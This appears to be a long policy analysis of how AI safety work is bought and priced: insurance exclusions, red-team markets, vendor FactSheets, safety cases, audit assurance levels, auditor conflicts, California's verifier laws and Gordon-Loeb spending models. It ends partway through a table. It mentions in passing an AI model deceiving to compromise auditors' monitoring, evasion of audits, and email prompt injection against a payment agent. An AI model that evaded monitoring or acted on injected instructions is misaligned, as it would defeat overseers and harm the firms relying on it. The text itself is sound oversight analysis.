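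PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI risks by April 2026, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. A review of filings in 49 states and Washington, D.C. found 4,078 records of these exclusions by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that no state-approved standard product replaced the lost cover, whereas separate cyber policies were already on sale when insurers excluded cyber risk.

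The records overstate how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply the one it filed. In July ISO's parent company confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In December insurers were still deciding how much AI risk to keep (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons expects court fights over what the exclusions cover.

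An exclusion gives a company some reason to buy safety work, because the company now bears the loss itself. But the exclusion applies whether or not a builder tested its AI estimating tool, so the insurer does not reward testing. A small firm that a large claim would bankrupt anyway may forgo safety work and take the risk.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Insurers' main technical worry is that a single fault could produce claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are

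1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million

If the claims are independent, about $19 million covers them in 99.5% of years. If all the customers instead use one model, and the only danger is a fault that triggers every policy together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs the full $1 billion to cover claims in 99.5% of years.

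That money is expensive to keep available. If premiums supply the first $10 million, investors must supply another $9 million when claims are independent and $990 million when they share a cause. If investors want a return of 10% a year, each premium rises by $900 when claims are independent and by $99,000 when they share a cause. Few companies would pay the resulting $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

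The correlation doesn't need to be perfect to matter. The standard deviation of total claims, a measure of how much they vary from year to year, is

L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of policies, p the chance of a claim on each, L its size and ρ the correlation between any two policies. With ρ at zero, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to $10.4 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to $99.5 million.

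A rare shared fault is also easy to overlook. If each policy has a 0.9% chance of an independent claim and there is a 0.1% chance that a fault triggers claims on all of them, about $18 million would still cover the claims in 99.5% of years. The insurer would look sound until the shared fault occurred and it lost $1 billion.

Real customers use different models, but three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Splitting the 1,000 policies evenly among three models, each with its own 1% chance of a fault, would cut the money needed from $1 billion to about $333 million. Trout and colleagues point out that many developers also keep a second provider as a backup. This helps when the main model stops working, but less when that model gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

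Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures at the model provider. This keeps them solvent but removes their reason to pay for tests of the shared model, even though such tests could protect every customer at once. An insurer that covered such failures might still leave the testing to others. Halving the 1% chance of a shared fault would save the whole group $5 million a year in expected claims, but an insurer with 50 of the policies would save only $250,000, so it would not buy a $1 million test alone. Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund such research jointly, as American car insurers do with crash tests.

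Even then, private insurers could not cover the largest losses. For these, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers and backed by governments. CSIS favours a similar arrangement modelled on American nuclear power, in which each operator carries private insurance, the industry shares the next layer of losses and the government backs both.

### Requiring insurance in government contracts

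Brundage and colleagues propose that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions. They also propose that frontier AI companies selling to governments be required to have explicit cover for AI risks, through either a special or a general policy. An official who cannot judge a developer's safety work could then at least check whether an insurer had agreed to cover the developer's AI risks. With quick decisions on exclusions, customers would also know whether they needed a specialist insurer. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

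Some experts doubt that governments need to intervene. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market should develop, as one did for cyber insurance. The new specialist policies partly support this argument, but they mostly serve companies that use AI, while the proposal is about developers.

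AI developers struggle to buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models. A government that required bidders to hold billions in cover might find none eligible, but if it set no minimum, a $1 million policy would satisfy the requirement.

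A developer could also insure itself through a subsidiary called a captive. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but no outsider would have a stake in checking the developer's safeguards. The contract would therefore have to require an independent insurer.

The limit on a policy also affects which safeguards an insurer cares about. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover and each year faces a 1% chance of a $300 million loss and a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the disaster and $3 million from the smaller loss. But the insurer never pays more than $300 million, so its own expected cost is $300,000 a year from the disaster and $3 million from the smaller loss. It would sensibly spend most of its effort on preventing the smaller loss.

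## Can a buyer tell good safety work from bad?

Suppose a bank wants to hire a red team but cannot tell thorough firms from careless ones. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a thorough test costs the firm $30,000 to carry out and is worth $40,000 to the bank, while a careless one costs $10,000 and is worth $12,000. If half the firms are thorough, a test is worth $26,000 on average, so the bank won't pay more than that. Thorough firms would lose money at this price, so they leave. The bank realises that only careless firms remain and offers at most $12,000. Nobody sells a thorough test, even though one priced at $35,000 would have suited both sides.

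The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In symbols, thorough firms stay only if

q × V + (1 − q) × v ≥ C

where q is the share of firms that are thorough, V and v are what thorough and careless tests are worth to the buyer, and C is the cost of a thorough test. With these numbers, q has to be at least 64%. A market can therefore work well while most sellers are good and collapse after a modest influx of bad ones. A procurement rule that suddenly makes hundreds of vendors buy a test could cause such an influx.

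Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Red teams would find it hard to offer a guarantee, because a later attack may use a fault that did not exist when they tested the product. Buyers of AI safety mostly need better evidence, either about the AI product or about the people who checked it.

### What vendors disclose when governments ask

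The cheapest way for a buyer to get evidence is to ask the seller. The GovAI Coalition, formed in 2023, is a group of American state and local governments. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how a product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets and draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

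Two of the researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit. An answer got 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a vendor with a good product could still get a 1.

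Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned some measure of performance. None of the vendors that gave results had used a publicly available dataset.

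An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing what dataset was used to test the system. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a tax office's chatbot answers 98% of routine questions correctly but only 50% of difficult ones. It would score 90% on a test in which five-sixths of the questions were routine. If half the public's questions were difficult, it would answer only 74% correctly.

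In theory, good vendors should end this silence themselves if disclosure is inexpensive and credible and buyers penalise vendors that stay quiet. The best vendor publishes its results to stand out, the next best then looks bad unless it does the same, and so on until only the worst are silent. Kuehnert and colleagues found several reasons why this did not happen here.

Disclosure was risky for vendors because the forms could become public. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, meaning that a competitor could get the answers through a freedom of information request. Small firms without legal staff worried most. Other vendors could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training data. The coalition also keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, so many vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. One vendor promised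 on its form to "revolutionize government operations".

Buyers did little to penalise vague answers. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. Some officials lacked the expertise to judge this, and one official said they did not care how the product worked as long as it solved the problem.

The researchers still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that mandatory human review dealt with bias, so an official could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. Another agency told its vendor to do the best it could, and got an imperfect but honest answer. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone, and advise governments to add audits, pilots or tests of their own. They volunteered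 in the coalition during the study, which may have led them to favour the forms slightly, but their criticism is severe enough that this hardly matters.

### Sharper questions and the penalty for lying

Narrower questions could avoid some of the vagueness. An official can ask for the score, the measure, the dataset, the version of the model, the date and the name of whoever ran the test, rather than asking how well a product performs. Even an official who knows little about AI can then see what a vendor has left blank. With a shared set of questions, each town doesn't have to write its own, and a vendor can answer once for many buyers. IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE for governments buying AI, is meant to give officials a common process for evaluating vendors and their products.

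A buyer could similarly ask a red-teaming firm how many days it worked, what access it had, which attacks it tried and whether the client could edit the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers much of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, it deals with the evaluator's identity, the scope of the test, and limits on access and publication. A contract could require this information for every test report at almost no cost.

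A vendor can still answer a precise question falsely, but the law against deceiving customers provides one check. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations by the two companies. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry uses the FTC's existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it needs no new AI law.

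The FTC has not announced a finding against either company, and an inquiry of this kind can do little about vague claims. "Our filter blocks 99% of these 500 attacks" is easier to disprove than "we take safety seriously", so a company worried about the FTC may prefer the vaguer claim. Buyers can counter this by requiring bidders to make specific claims.

### Comparing products on the same test

Buyers do not have to trust a vendor's figures if an outsider runs the same test on every product. In an invented example, a testing firm tries the same 25 kinds of attack on three chatbots and publishes how often each chatbot gives a forbidden answer. Chatbot A does so in 1% of attempts, B in 4% and C in 51%.

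This is the kind of comparison that was missing from the FactSheets, and an official needs no expertise to use it.

Small differences deserve less attention. If the firm made the same number of attempts with each of the 25 kinds of attack, a chatbot that always failed against one kind and never against the others would score 4%, so the gap between A and B could come from a single kind. One kind could not explain C's score, because a chatbot has to fail against at least 13 kinds to reach 51%.

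A model that resists these attacks may also give wrong answers, so a test of accuracy could rank the models differently. A public test of general models cannot cover the thousands of applications that vendors build on them, such as a town's tool for reviewing building permits. Once a score affects sales, developers have reason to train for the test. The testing firm could keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly, but buyers would then have to trust its choice of attacks. If the firm also sells security work, the developers it ranks are potential customers.

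### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The supplier has to make this argument, whereas a buyer given only a test score has to work out whether the product is safe enough for a particular job.

For the wholesaler whose AI agent pays invoices, the main claim might be that no email can make the company pay a fraudster. The supplier could support it with three smaller claims:

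1. The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details. The evidence is the agent's permissions and a test of them.
2. A clerk phones the supplier before making any change. The evidence is six months of call records.
3. The clerk takes the phone number from a list that the agent cannot edit. The evidence is an inspection of that list.

This is more useful than test reports because it makes a missing step easier to see. A buyer who has never heard of prompt injection can still ask what happens when the clerk is on holiday, or what stops a fraudster from invoicing for goods nobody ordered. The second question shows that the three claims do not fully support the main one.

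Safety cases also show how quickly doubts add up. If an argument needs ten separate claims to be true and the buyer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A supplier can strengthen the argument by adding a safeguard that works even if one of the others fails.

The supplier writes the safety case, however, and wants it to show that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway. The errors got through even though the defence ministry had paid for the safety case and had an independent adviser. A safety case therefore needs a reader with the skill, time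 and access to challenge it, and most buyers of AI have no such reader.

### Certifying people, methods and firms

A certificate saves the buyer from reading the evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies relied on ISO standards and SOC 2, a common report on how a company protects data, as signs that a vendor was well run. No comparable certificate covered how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular job.

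The UK government decided in its 2025 roadmap to begin by certifying the people who do assurance, because of problems with the alternatives. Certifying a method, such as a test for bias, could make different firms' work more consistent. But assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, many firms stayed out because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average, which is often longer than AI developers take to replace a model.

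Accrediting whole firms would give buyers the simplest signal, but the government judged that assurance firms' work varies so much that one set of requirements would be hard to write. The nearest workable option was to certify a firm's management system, which shows that the firm is organised but not that its testers are good.

It was easier to start with skills because related professions, such as cyber security and internal audit, already have courses and certificates. The government suggested auditing as the first specialism because it is more mature than the rest of the field. It asked its consortium to write a framework of the skills assurers need and to list the information they need from clients. The list may matter as much as the certificate, since even a well-qualified auditor will find little without access to the system.

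Some kind of quality control seems necessary. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. But a buyer could not tell from a personal certificate whether a tool works, or whether a qualified tester spent two days on a job or 20. In the bank's case, requiring a certificate would exclude firms that cannot do thorough work, but not firms that can but choose to do less to save money.

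### Audits with inside access

The strongest evidence comes from auditors who can see information the company would not publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a buyer can place in an audit's conclusion. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, including cost figures they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Readiness |
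|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; some internal information | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practice | Achievable |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | More of the system's workings; safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
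| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and staff; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The main difference between levels 1 and 2 is how much the auditors take on trust. At level 1, they might report that in three weeks they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that it had followed its release rules, and confirm that the model they tested was the one customers use.

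Level 1 is feasible today, and Level 2 is probably feasible in part. METR's 2026 assessment of four developers' internal models partly reached Level 2, but only because the developers chose to take part. Levels 3 and 4 are still research projects. A contract that required them now would either get no bids or encourage auditors to exaggerate.

Even a good audit can become outdated when the developer changes the system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings, and want the conclusion to lapse when any of these changes materially. An official could then check whether an audit still applies without understanding how the auditors reached their conclusions. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

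These audits cost at least ten times as much as the wholesaler's $30,000 red-teaming exercise, so few buyers could commission one. They make sense when the developer pays once and thousands of buyers rely on the result, but that arrangement creates a conflict of interest.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor who upsets a client may not be hired again. Softening a report pays if

d × R > g × P

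Here d is how much a softer report raises the auditor's chance of keeping the client, R is the profit from that client's future work, g is the chance that someone discovers the softening, and P is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose R is $500,000 and a softer report raises the chance of keeping the client from 50% to 90%. The auditor then gains $200,000 on average. If discovery would cost it $2 million in other business, softening the report loses money on average once g passes 10%. If discovery would cost it only $400,000, g has to pass 50%.

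Auditors in other fields avoid depending on one client, and some rules treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where a client threatens its independence. Frontier AI may have too few developers for auditors to stay under that limit. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each, so Brundage and colleagues think auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work. Many of the best experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

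Assigning auditors is the most direct remedy. If a regulator or industry body chooses the auditor, the auditor can no longer win repeat business with a lenient report, and d falls to about zero. Pooled fees support this by having every developer pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, but they do little if developers still choose their auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest payment by insurers or large customers. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but competition has led some cyber insurers to accept shallow checks.

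Good experimental evidence supports assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them, although it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

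The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assigning auditors would achieve without repeat measurements. AI audits are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke. Developers also control access to future models, a power that the factories did not have. METR doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models. Assigned auditors would need a legal or contractual right of access. Otherwise, developers could punish a harsh report by refusing access to later models, even if they had no control over the auditors' pay.

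A body that audits the auditors would raise g and P. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would set standards, inspect auditors' work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay more than a government does, as it would need to in order to hire people who understand frontier models. Its board would have strong representation from outside both AI companies and audit firms, to keep the industry from capturing it.

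Such a body escapes the lemons problem only if it can recognise poor work. One method is to give a second team the same access and compare the results. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. Still, if the first team had found only two of the second team's ten, there would clearly be reason to question its work. A large buyer could use the same method on its own red teams, but it would have to pay for two.

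### California's two laws

California has begun to build a public system for judging auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. *California Creates Independent AI Assessor Framework* (Abdullahi, 2026) says they give outside assessors a formal role. One bill lets the state designate expert assessors, and the other requires some auditors to register.

The first law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for reasons including misleading reports and lapses in cyber security. Each designated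 organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.

The law makes only the easiest reform to how verifiers are paid. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of bribe. The company can still choose a different verifier the next year, so d in the formula above does not change.

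The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter about conduct. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Their reports must list what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. They cannot audit their own work or assign someone who had a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and anyone can report misconduct to the state. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job at the client during the audit, but it dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining a client for a year afterwards.

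Registration does not test an auditor's skill, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors it lists. A red team that a bank hires for its own reasons probably would not have to register. Registration could still be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the scheme. If fees had to cover all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme but lets the state charge less.

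Neither law creates much demand by itself. SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. California could create some demand by asking its own vendors for a designated verifier's report instead of an attestation. MLex (2026) expects audit requirements to follow now that the state is preparing a list of people who could do the audits.

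Earlier drafts of the law offered developers a much stronger reason to buy. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that certification would at first have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the proposal an "immunity shield" and noted that its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case.

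Verifiers probably lost a good deal of business when the liability shield was dropped. But a certificate that protected a developer from $5 million in expected damages would have been worth $5 million whether the verifier was thorough or careless, and it would have been easier to get from a careless one.

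## How safety can be priced

A buyer who can recognise careful safety work still has to decide how much of it to buy. As in the insurance example, a safeguard is worth the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million fraud from 3% to 1%, it is worth $200,000 a year to whoever would bear the loss. That figure is enough to decide whether to buy a safeguard that comes in only one size. But companies can usually buy more or less testing and monitoring, and each extra dollar tends to buy less protection than the one before.

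### The best amount to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the best amount for computer security. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing new on security. Spending z lowers that probability, and in the simplest version they study it falls to

v / (αz + 1)

Here α measures how much protection each dollar buys. If α is one per million dollars, spending $1 million halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and spending a total of $3 million cuts it to a quarter of its original level.

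The firm wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss, which is z + vL/(αz + 1), where L is what a successful attack would cost it. An extra dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)². The firm should therefore stop when that figure has fallen to exactly one dollar, which gives

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

A hypothetical chatbot company faces one attack a year, each with a 10% chance of success (v = 0.1), and would lose $50 million if one succeeded. Its expected loss is $5 million, and the formula puts the best amount to spend at (√5 − 1) × $1 million, or about $1.2 million. The first million reduces the expected loss by $2.5 million, but a second would reduce it by only about $830,000, so the full second million isn't worth spending. Spending $1.2 million cuts the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 4.5%.

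The formula also implies that a company with less than $10 million to lose should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar rule for firms that deploy AI, which should buy no AI-specific defence until the model's capability and the size of a possible loss together pass a threshold. Above that threshold, the best level of spending grows roughly with the square root of the stakes.

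Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two classes of function they study, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, about 37%, of its expected loss. In the version above, the limit is 25%, and the chatbot company is just below it at 24.7%. In the other class, very weak systems are expensive to protect, so the best spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls. In one of their examples, a firm should spend money only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

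The limit assumes that the firm already has some security, so new spending has no fixed cost, and that returns diminish smoothly. It also assumes that the firm faces one threat, whose frequency it cannot change, and cares only about average losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions, while other researchers have found cases where it fails. AI safety work often has fixed costs, because a red team must learn how a system works before it can find anything. The 37% figure is therefore a useful check on a budget, but it does not always hold.

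### What the company leaves out

If a successful attack on the chatbot would cost society $5 billion, mostly in losses to people who have never dealt with the company, the best amount to spend from society's point of view is (√500 − 1) × $1 million, or about $21 million. That is about 17 times what the company would choose. The extra $20 million would prevent about $201 million in expected losses, but the company would have borne only $2 million of them.

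Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets, so the $21 million is only an illustration. A society that especially wants to avoid disasters should probably spend more. The $21 million is only about 4% of society's expected loss because the optimal amount to spend grows much more slowly than the potential loss.

Better information wouldn't close this gap. If the company wrongly believed v was 0.05, it would spend about $580,000, and learning the true figure would raise that to $1.2 million. An excellent red team and an honest auditor could correct the company's mistake about its own risk, but they wouldn't give it a reason to spend the other $20 million.

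The gap varies with the kind of harm. A company whose AI agent pays a fraudster loses its own money. But Jardine, Leverett and Geer argue in *Hezah! Ransomware* that outsiders bear most of the costs of a data breach, so suffering one should give a firm little reason to invest in security. Competition can widen the gap further. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), an American think tank, argues that AI developers underinvest in defences against state-backed hackers because a company that spent enough on them would risk falling behind its rivals.

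### Liability, subsidies and rules

Liability makes the company pay for other people's losses. If it had to pay for all of them, L would be $5 billion for the company too, and it would spend $21 million. In practice it would often expect to pay less, so it would spend less.

| What the company expects to pay after a successful attack | What it chooses to spend | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
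| Its own losses of $50 million | $1.2 million | 4.5% |
| $500 million on average, because victims can prove one case in ten | $6.1 million | 1.4% |
| $1 billion, because it owns no more than that | $9 million | 1% |
| The full $5 billion | $21.4 million | 0.45% |

Even weak liability can be worth having, because a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm spends about five times as much on safety as one that pays for none.

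A subsidy instead lowers what the company pays for safety. To persuade the company to spend $21 million, the government would have to pay 99% of the bill, because the company bears only 1% of the losses. The government might as well buy the safeguards itself. Subsidies make more sense where the company bears much of the losses. If it bore half, a 50% subsidy would be enough.

A rule can require the safeguards. If the rule is a condition of a government contract, the company will compare the cost of complying with the profit from the contract. Raising its spending on safeguards from $1.2 million to $21.4 million would cost the company about $18 million a year, after subtracting the $2 million in losses it avoids. It would comply with a procurement rule only if it expected at least that much profit from selling to the government. If its government sales were smaller, it would give them up,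 like the DNA supplier with few federally funded customers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares these remedies in a model where one developer supplies several competing companies. The companies pay for accidents, and the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge them more for a safer model. The formula for the cost of accidents has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's. Competition leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it captures only part of the benefit. In one simple case, a developer that captures half the benefit does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry.

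In Tsoy's model, fines and minimum safety levels never reduce total spending on safety, but they cut profits, and a rule that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid that but need public money. The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes, so it is better evidence about a travel agency's chatbot than about biological weapons.

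### Harms too rare to count

All these calculations require knowing v, and for rare harms there may be no losses to count. If 20 developers each went five years without a catastrophe, they would have 100 years of experience between them. But if the true risk were 3% a year for each developer, there would still be about a 5% chance of no catastrophes in that time. At $5 billion per catastrophe, the record is compatible with an expected loss anywhere from almost nothing to $150 million a year for each developer.

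Someone has to estimate the risk, using methods such as threat models, capability tests and studies of near misses. A fixed fee suits this work because a seller who earned more for finding a higher risk would have a reason to exaggerate.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If society thought the chatbot's v was 0.025 when it was really 0.1, it would spend about $10 million instead of $21 million, and the total of spending and expected losses would be about $11 million a year above the minimum. If the decision were left to the company, which ignores everyone else's losses, the total would be $181 million a year above the minimum.

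### Paying for something that did not happen

Even after paying, a buyer may not be able to tell whether a safeguard works, because a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody attacked. A contract that pays a bonus for each year without an incident would therefore reward careless sellers almost as often as careful ones. If a careless seller had a 1% risk of an incident each year, it would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A careful seller with half that yearly risk would have a 95% chance.

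The buyer could demand compensation after an incident, but the sum would have to be very large. If careless work saves the seller $20,000 a year and adds half a percentage point to the risk of an incident, careful work is more profitable only if the penalty exceeds $4 million. Few young firms could afford that, so the threat would not deter them.

Payment by outcome works better if the buyer stages attacks itself. An agency could stage 50 a year without warning the seller. If a careful misuse-detection firm catches 90% of them and a careless one catches 60%, the careless firm misses 15 more. A penalty of about $1,400 for each miss would wipe out the $20,000 it saved by being careless. This only works if testers can imitate the harm safely and the staged attacks resemble real ones.

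### Attackers who adapt

A safeguard also loses value as attackers study it. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest in which attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defences they face. Attackers gain more from weakening defences when there is more defence to weaken, so a defender's spending can give attackers a reason to spend more too. Defenders can attack their own systems to find faults first, but repairing those faults without breaking anything takes longer than it takes an attacker to switch to a new trick.

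When attackers adapt, the gap between what a company would spend on safeguards and what would be best for society can widen. If attackers learn enough to halve α in the chatbot example, the $21 million of safeguards leaves a 0.86% chance of a successful attack instead of 0.45%. The best level of spending for society then rises to about $30 million, but the company on its own would cut its spending from $1.24 million to $1.16 million because each dollar now buys less protection.

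A subscription suits a threat that keeps changing, because the buyer pays for updates and can leave if they stop. A firm that has already been paid a one-off prize or fee has little reason to keep working. The buyer should still test the product before each renewal, since a seller can keep collecting fees for years from customers who want to avoid the trouble of changing suppliers. In Tsoy's model, subscriptions also lead developers to spend more on safety than per-token charges do, because per-token charges raise the cost of everything customers sell, so customers sell less and developers earn less from safety work.

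### Safeguards that protect other people

Spending on defence can protect others, or it can just send attackers elsewhere. As with DNA orders, turning a fraudster away achieves little for society if a rival then serves them. If 80% of the blocked attackers in the chatbot example succeeded elsewhere, the best amount for that one company to spend, from society's point of view, would fall from $21 million to $9 million. A rule that bound every developer would raise that amount again, because attackers would have fewer places to go.

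Sharing information has the opposite effect, since a warning about a new method helps every company that receives it. Bono finds that a defender's defences stay effective however many parts its system has, provided it can use what it learns from one part to protect the others. Otherwise, each added part spreads its spending more thinly. He argues that companies will therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on shared warnings, although he does not prove this for a whole market.

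Shared warnings, like tests of a model that many insurers cover, are best paid for jointly, because the service may not be worth its full price to any single developer. But a developer that expected the others to pay would prefer to contribute nothing. The service could limit its warnings to subscribers, or a government could pay for it and make the warnings available to everyone. Public funding is better when the warnings would also protect small companies that cannot afford the subscription.

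### Metrics that sellers can game

Whenever a payment depends on a number, the seller has a reason to improve the number instead of the product. Suppose an agency pays the seller of a misuse detector $100 for each of 1,000 test attacks the detector catches. A seller whose filter blocks every request would earn the full $100,000. The agency could also send 100,000 innocent requests and deduct $10 for each one blocked. That seller would then owe $900,000, while a seller whose filter caught 950 attacks and blocked 100 innocent requests would earn $94,000.

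AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* points out that safety benchmark scores closely track a model's general capabilities, so developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A government that paid for higher scores might be paying for models that developers would have built anyway. It could instead compare each model's score with those of similarly capable models and pay for the difference.

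Keeping the tests secret, changing them regularly and keeping the bonus small also help. If 80% of the payment is a fixed fee and 20% depends on the test, the seller has some reason to do well but less reason to neglect what the test leaves out. A panel of experts could decide the bonus instead, but sellers can learn what impresses a panel too, and experts' time is expensive.

### Six ways to pay

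| Payment | What earns the seller more | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Finishing sooner | Threat models and risk estimates | Careless work earns the same fee |
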